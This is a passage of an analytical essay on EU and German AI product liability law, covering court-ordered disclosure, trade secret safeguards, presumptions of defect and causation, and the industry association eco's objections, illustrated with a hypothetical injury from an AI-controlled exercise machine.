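By October 2025 eco had dropped the demand and accepted that courts decide, but it asked for limits on what they may order. It wanted them to apply § 19 restrictively, always check proportionality and prefer other evidence where it exists. It said companies should have to disclose trade secrets only to a narrow extent and under strict confidentiality. eco had also become less favourable to disclosure itself. It stressed how much software companies depend on keeping their source code and algorithms secret, and it no longer mentioned that disclosure can build trust.

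eco did not explain the change. The most likely reason is that the directive had already given the decision to the courts, and Germany could not take it away again. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, made the general point at the hearing: anyone who objected to the substance of the directive should have done so in Brussels.

Most of what eco asked for in 2025 was in the bill the government later sent to the Bundestag. § 19 requires the court to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and to consider trade secrets in doing so. It does not expressly tell courts to prefer other evidence, but disclosing source code is not necessary if the logs are enough to decide the matter.

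This will probably happen often with AI. The source code of a neural network does little to explain why the system assigned a particular weight to a particular customer, and logs and repeated tests usually reveal more. That supports eco's request as it applies to source code, but weakens eco's earlier claim that the evidence would mostly be in the algorithms. Applying the preference to all evidence would be unfair, however, because claimants would have to work through weaker evidence first while the defendant kept the better evidence to itself.

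### Keeping secrets safe in court

When the claimant's side needs to see a trade secret, the German bill applies §§ 16 to 20 of the Trade Secrets Act. The court can classify information as confidential if it may be a trade secret. Companies can propose this classification and must give good reasons for it, but they do not need full proof. This gives them part of what eco wanted in 2022.

Those involved in the case must then keep the information confidential and may not use it for anything else, even after the case ends. The court can, on its own initiative, exclude the public from hearings and limit access to the documents to a few people. Anyone who breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 100,000 euros or up to six months in detention. The measures are at the court's discretion, whereas eco had asked for binding ones.

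The bill does not provide for an in-camera procedure, in which only the judge or a neutral expert sees the evidence. At least one person from each party and the parties' lawyers must have access. DIHK's *Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), published the day before eco's statement, called for procedural safeguards, and DIHK's *Modernizing Product Liability Law* gives in-camera procedures as an example. eco asked for protective mechanisms without saying which.

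Kulaga set out the case in detail for the hearing. French courts can restrict a secret document to the judge or an expert. Austrian courts can have a company disclose its secret only to a court-appointed expert. DIHK proposed wording for § 19 based on the Austrian model, under which the expert would examine the material and write a summary that leaves out the secrets. DIHK argued that companies with valuable know-how might otherwise wonder whether their know-how is safer in another EU country.

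DIHK also cited a February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on a person's right to information about an automated credit check. A company that objects that the information contains trade secrets must give it to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests. DIHK concluded that German law needs an in-camera procedure for product liability too, which is a considerable step from a case about data protection. The judgment more clearly addresses eco's old demand, because it denies companies the final say on their own secrets.

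The revised Product Liability Directive makes it difficult, though not impossible, for a competitor to use a claimant to obtain a company's files, which was DIHK's main fear. Only natural persons can claim, so the competitor would have to find someone with a plausible injury or other covered damage and then persuade them to break a court's secrecy order. The danger would have been greater under the AI Liability Directive, which would also have let companies sue. Even vzbv conceded in 2022 that trade secret protection is easier to justify against business claimants. DIHK is right that some secrets are worth far more than the maximum fine of 100,000 euros, though whoever misuses one may also owe the company damages.

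An in-camera procedure disadvantages the claimant, who cannot challenge evidence she has not seen. The Austrian model still seems reasonable for source code, because neither she nor her lawyer could understand much of it without an expert. It would go too far for logs and test reports, since these may be the core of her case and her own expert should be able to question them. Support for the idea also comes from outside industry, as Wagner called for an in-camera procedure in his opinion for the Bundestag.

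Methmann wanted an exception to the secrecy rules so that consumers who learn of illegal conduct through disclosure could report it to recognised consumer organisations, even after the court has classified the information. Without it, a claimant who discovers that a defect endangers thousands of other users might have to keep quiet about it.

### The cost of keeping records

eco had also predicted that the disclosure rules would create extra paperwork. The Bundesregierung put the cost of disclosure for all companies together at about 26,000 euros a year, and expected no other change in what it costs businesses to comply with the law. That is a remarkably low figure. A single dispute over source code could cost more in lawyers and experts.

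The estimate also seems to leave out record-keeping, which other associations considered the larger burden. The Deutscher Anwaltverein expected companies to document their products over long periods, because the ten-year limit on claims rises to 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Kulaga added that records of a failed test could count against a company unless it also recorded what it changed afterwards.

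§ 19 covers only evidence that a party already has, so it does not require anyone to create records. But a company without records will find it harder to defend itself, so many will probably keep more. eco was probably right to expect extra costs. The increase should be smaller for makers of high-risk AI, because the AI Act already requires them to keep much of this documentation.

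## Presumptions of fault, defect and causation

Even with the logs and test reports, the clinics' customer may be unable to prove why the exercise machine set such a heavy weight, and the developer may not know either. Presumptions matter most in cases like this, because they decide who loses when the evidence does not settle the question. eco objected to them in 2022 and 2025, both times calling them a reversal of the burden of proof.

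### Fault-based claims under the AI Liability Directive

Article 3(5) of the draft AI Liability Directive set out a presumption of fault. If a company being sued disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court had to presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. A developer that withheld its test reports despite such an order would have had to show that it had tested properly. Refusing a customer's request before any court was involved did not trigger the presumption. The European Commission wanted to spare claimants the delay and cost of enforcing the order in other ways. The presumption applied only to high-risk AI systems, because courts could order disclosure only for those systems.

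Article 4(1) dealt with causation. With AI, a claimant has to show that the defendant's carelessness affected the system's output and that the output caused the damage. The court would have presumed the link between carelessness and output if three conditions were all met:

1. The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3(5). The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred.
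2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, caused the damage.

This presumption could have applied to a company whose AI system caused an accident while running outside its permitted area of operation. It could not have applied to a company that had only failed to file documents with an authority, because missing paperwork does not change what a system does. A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system would have had to rely on a breach of one of five AI Act requirements, which covered training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and prompt correction of problems.

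Under Article 4(4), the presumption did not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. Under Article 4(5), it applied to other AI systems only if the court considered the link excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. Private users were mostly exempt, so someone who bought an AI lawnmower and simply switched it on would not have faced the presumption. Every defendant could rebut it, for example by showing that their fault could not have caused the damage.

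### Strict liability claims under the revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the official text of the revised Product Liability Directive, starts from the ordinary rule. Under Article 10, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The same article then sets out five presumptions, which § 20 of the German bill follows closely:

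| Condition | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence (in the German bill: despite a court order) | The product was defective |
| The claimant proves that the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The claimant proves that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | The product was defective |
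| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The directive lets defendants rebut all five presumptions. The German bill has no rebuttal clause, but the Code of Civil Procedure generally allows a party to disprove a statutory presumption. It is less clear whether this covers the presumption for excessive difficulty, because the German government wrote that the court "assumes" the fact and explained in its notes that proof of likelihood is enough. German courts have to read the law in line with the directive, so defendants should still be able to rebut this presumption. eco did not ask for a sentence confirming this, although it was worried about the burden of proof.

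Some of this was already law under the old directive. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2015 the Court held that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the individual device was faulty. In 2017 it allowed national courts to infer defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence in a vaccine case, even though scientists did not agree on the link.

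### One injury under both laws

Suppose the clinics' fine-tuning was too minor to make them liable as manufacturers, and the customer sues the developer, which can still update the system.

Under the AI Liability Directive, she would have had to prove that the developer was careless, for instance because it released the system without an upper limit on the weights. If the system was not high-risk, she could not have relied on disclosure or the presumption of fault. She would also have had to prove that the weight injured her shoulder, and show that the missing limit had probably led to that weight. The court would also have had to find that fully proving this link was excessively difficult. The developer would have had to disprove the link only if all these conditions were met, perhaps by showing that the weight was below any limit a careful developer would have chosen.

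Under the revised Product Liability Directive, the developer's liability does not depend on carelessness. If the machine set 150 kilos for a customer who normally lifts 15, and she proves that this injured her, the court will probably find an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. If it set 20 kilos, the malfunction is not obvious and she will need the logs. If the developer ignores an order to disclose them, the court presumes a defect.

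The hardest case is when the developer hands over everything and the logs record only that the model set the weight at 20 kilos. The customer can then argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she still has to show that a defect is likely. An expert might run the system on her data and find that it repeatedly sets the weight too high, or other clinics might report similar injuries. If she establishes the defect, the court will probably presume causation, because a shoulder injury is a typical result of too much weight.

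The developer can reply that 20 kilos was reasonable for someone with her training record. It can also ask the court for her medical records to show that the shoulder had been injured before. Blaming the clinic's staff for entering the wrong data will help only if the system was not defective or the defect did not contribute to the injury. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the damage, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the customer.

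The AI Liability Directive would therefore have added little to strict liability for physical injuries, but it would have mattered more to the rejected loan applicant.

### Is this a reversal of the burden of proof?

eco argued in 2022 that Articles 3 and 4 essentially moved the burden of proof from claimants to defendants. Companies would have to show that allegations against them were false, which could be difficult or even impossible. Some would have to go to great lengths to do so, at the price of more bureaucracy and higher costs.

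The Commission denied that its proposal reversed the burden of proof. It said it had chosen rebuttable presumptions as the least interventionist tool, because a reversal would expose companies to more liability and might hold back innovation. Industry had already influenced this choice through the Commission's public consultation, which received 233 responses. Businesses warned against a complete shift of the burden of proof, though many, especially smaller ones, were open to easing it.

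The Commission was right on the wording. If the burden of proof had been reversed, the customer could have alleged that the developer was careless, and the developer would have had to disprove it. Under Article 4, the customer had to establish the carelessness before the court presumed anything about causation. The two presumptions came closest to a reversal when a defendant disobeyed a court order. The court could then presume fault and also that the fault had influenced the output, but the defendant could avoid this by obeying the order.

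eco's worry survives in the cost of rebuttal. Once a presumption applies, the developer of an opaque system faces the same difficulty as the claimant. It cannot open up a neural network and point to the absence of a defect. It can rerun the session, test thousands of similar cases and pay experts, and the result may still be inconclusive, in which case the developer loses. The presumptions therefore do shift the risk of unexplained accidents to companies. That seems fair to me­asure against who controls the risk: the developer chose the technology, and it can test the system, keep logs and buy insurance, while the customer can do none of this. The European Union gave a similar reason for easing the burden of proof. As National Law Review quotes the directive, manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person".

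*Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), by DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, goes further and claims that §§ 19 and 20 contradict fundamental principles of German civil procedure. This seems exaggerated for § 20. German courts can already accept one party's account of a document's contents if the other party fails to produce it when obliged to. § 20 applies a similar idea more strictly, since the court must presume a defect.

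### Late answers, missing records and unknown uses

eco called the presumption in Article 3(5) automatic and therefore inappropriate. A company might miss a deadline for many reasons, it argued, particularly in complex cases where collecting the information takes time and money. It might also be unclear whether the company had all the relevant information.

The presumption was automatic in that the court had to apply it whenever a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order, whatever the reason. But the defendant could rebut it. A company that was merely late could have done so with the late documents, unless national rules on deadlines excluded them. The draft also required states to give companies a way to challenge disclosure orders. An express exception for excusable delay would still have been sensible.

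The point about missing information is weaker, because a developer cannot be punished for withholding logs it never had. A company also gains little by keeping no logs, since the claimant can then more easily argue under the revised Product Liability Directive that proof is excessively difficult.

eco's objection actually fits the revised Product Liability Directive better than the draft it was written about. Under Article 3(5), the court would have presumed only the breach that the missing evidence was supposed to prove. Under Article 10, failure to disclose relevant evidence leads to a presumption that the product was defective, even if the missing document concerned only one aspect of it. Courts can reduce the risk by ordering only what is necessary, but eco did not raise the issue in 2025.

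eco also argued that manufacturers may not know in what context someone used their product, or whether the user ignored the instructions. This is true of a model that customers download and run themselves. It is less true of a cloud service, whose provider often has better records than the user. The AI Liability Directive gave defendants no matching right to evidence from the claimant, so eco had a good point in 2022. The revised Product Liability Directive does give them such a right, and a claimant who relies on an obvious malfunction must show that it happened during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

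### How difficult is "excessively difficult"?

eco did not understand why, under Article 4(4), the defendant had to show that the claimant had access to enough information. The claimant, it suggested, could reasonably explain why the available information was insufficient. eco expected the AI Act's transparency rules to make a great deal of information available, so that courts would need the presumption less often.

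The developer knows what its documentation contains, and the claimant knows whether she can find and afford an expert. So it would have been reasonable to make her explain her difficulties and then let the developer respond. The revised Product Liability Directive takes roughly this approach. According to one of its recitals, the claimant has to argue that proving her case is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI system works. The defendant can contest her arguments.

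eco welcomed the limit in Article 4(5) for systems that are not high-risk, but feared that the words "excessively difficult" left courts so much room that the limit would protect companies poorly. The same expression is now in Article 10 and § 20. The recitals name some factors for courts to consider, including the use of machine learning, but they set no threshold. A court could find excessive difficulty in almost every case about a neural network, or only where experts have tried and failed to explain the result.

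The word "likely" is just as vague, and it matters more. German courts normally require a judge to be convinced of a fact, so accepting likelihood is a large change for them. The change may be much smaller in Ireland, where civil claimants ordinarily have to show only that something is more probable than not.

A court that considers defect and causation separately can also make a developer pay for an injury that a defect probably did not cause. Suppose "likely" means more than 50 percent. An expert puts the chance that the system is defective at 60 percent, and the chance that such a defect, if it exists, caused the injury at 60 percent as well. Both are likely, but the chance that a defect caused the injury is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. The court can avoid this result by estimating the overall chance that a defect caused the injury, but the directive does not clearly require it to do so.

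This supports eco's 2025 request for clear, uniform EU guidelines on when the presumptions apply. However, the guidelines would not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

### Liability despite the state of the art

In 2025 eco argued that companies cannot rule out every risk or fully explain every causal link when a digital product keeps evolving or interacts with other firms' applications. It said that if courts applied the presumptions too broadly, manufacturers could become liable "practically automatically", even if they had kept to the state of science and technology.

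Part of this is an objection to strict liability itself, which has never excused a manufacturer for following good practice.

Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. § 9 of the German bill keeps this defence, and software makers can use it even when they lose the separate defence for later defects, as they often do. eco's statement does not mention the defence for undiscoverable defects, although that defence is a direct answer to the claim that liability would be almost automatic.

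It is uncertain how much the defence will help AI companies. The developer has to prove that it applies, and the relevant date is no longer fixed at the product's launch, so the developer has to keep up with research for as long as it controls the system. If scientists publish a test in June that would have exposed the system's error, the developer cannot claim in December that the error was undiscoverable. A court might also decide that, because everyone knows neural networks sometimes produce absurd results, this kind of error was discoverable even if the particular one was not. The defence would then rarely succeed, and eco's fear would be more realistic.

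The defence will also vary between member states. Article 18 lets them keep existing rules that exclude it, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, and introduce new exclusions for specific types of product where the public interest justifies them. Germany's bill excludes the defence for certain products containing genetically modified organisms, but not for AI. A German software company could lose the defence when it sells to customers in another country, and eco normally objects to this kind of fragmentation.

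### More unfounded claims, or too few successful ones?

eco predicted that easier proof would encourage people to sue and produce a large number of unfounded claims. It gave no figures, and neither law could have supplied any, because one was withdrawn and the other is only now taking effect.

There are only forecasts of the effect on litigation, and they conflict. In GDV's *Stellungnahme des Gesamtverbandes der Deutschen Versicherungswirtschaft*, German insurers expect court cases to become more numerous, longer, more complex and more expensive. The Bundesregierung estimated that the disclosure rules would cost the state courts only about 35,000 euros a year, which suggests that it expects few additional disputes. The Bundesrat considers past case numbers a poor guide, because the reform makes claims much easier to bring.

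eco may well be right that the number of claims will rise, but a rise would not show that the additional claims are unfounded. Some will come from people who had a good case before and could not prove it. The Commission even expected disclosure to prevent some lawsuits, since people could learn early that they had no case or had suspected the wrong company. Better evidence should come from the appeal judgments that member states must now publish, and from the Commission's first evaluation of the directive, due by 9 December 2030.

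Critics on the other side thought the 2022 proposals would help too few people. If vzbv was right that the customer misjudged by fraud-detection software could not make her claim plausible, the presumption in Article 3(5) would not have helped her either. It applied only when a defendant disobeyed a court order, and the court would not have issued one against the insurer. She would have had to prove, without inside information, that the software's provider had broken the AI Act, for instance by using poor training data.

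In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), the German law professor Philipp Hacker criticised the Commission's approach more broadly, calling it half-hearted because victims would depend mainly on disclosure and narrowly defined presumptions. For the AI Liability Directive, his criticism is more convincing than eco's claim of a reversal, since a claimant had to prove so much before Article 4 helped her. It is less convincing for the revised Product Liability Directive as adopted, because the final text dropped the Commission's separate requirement that claimants relying on excessive difficulty show that the product had contributed to the damage.
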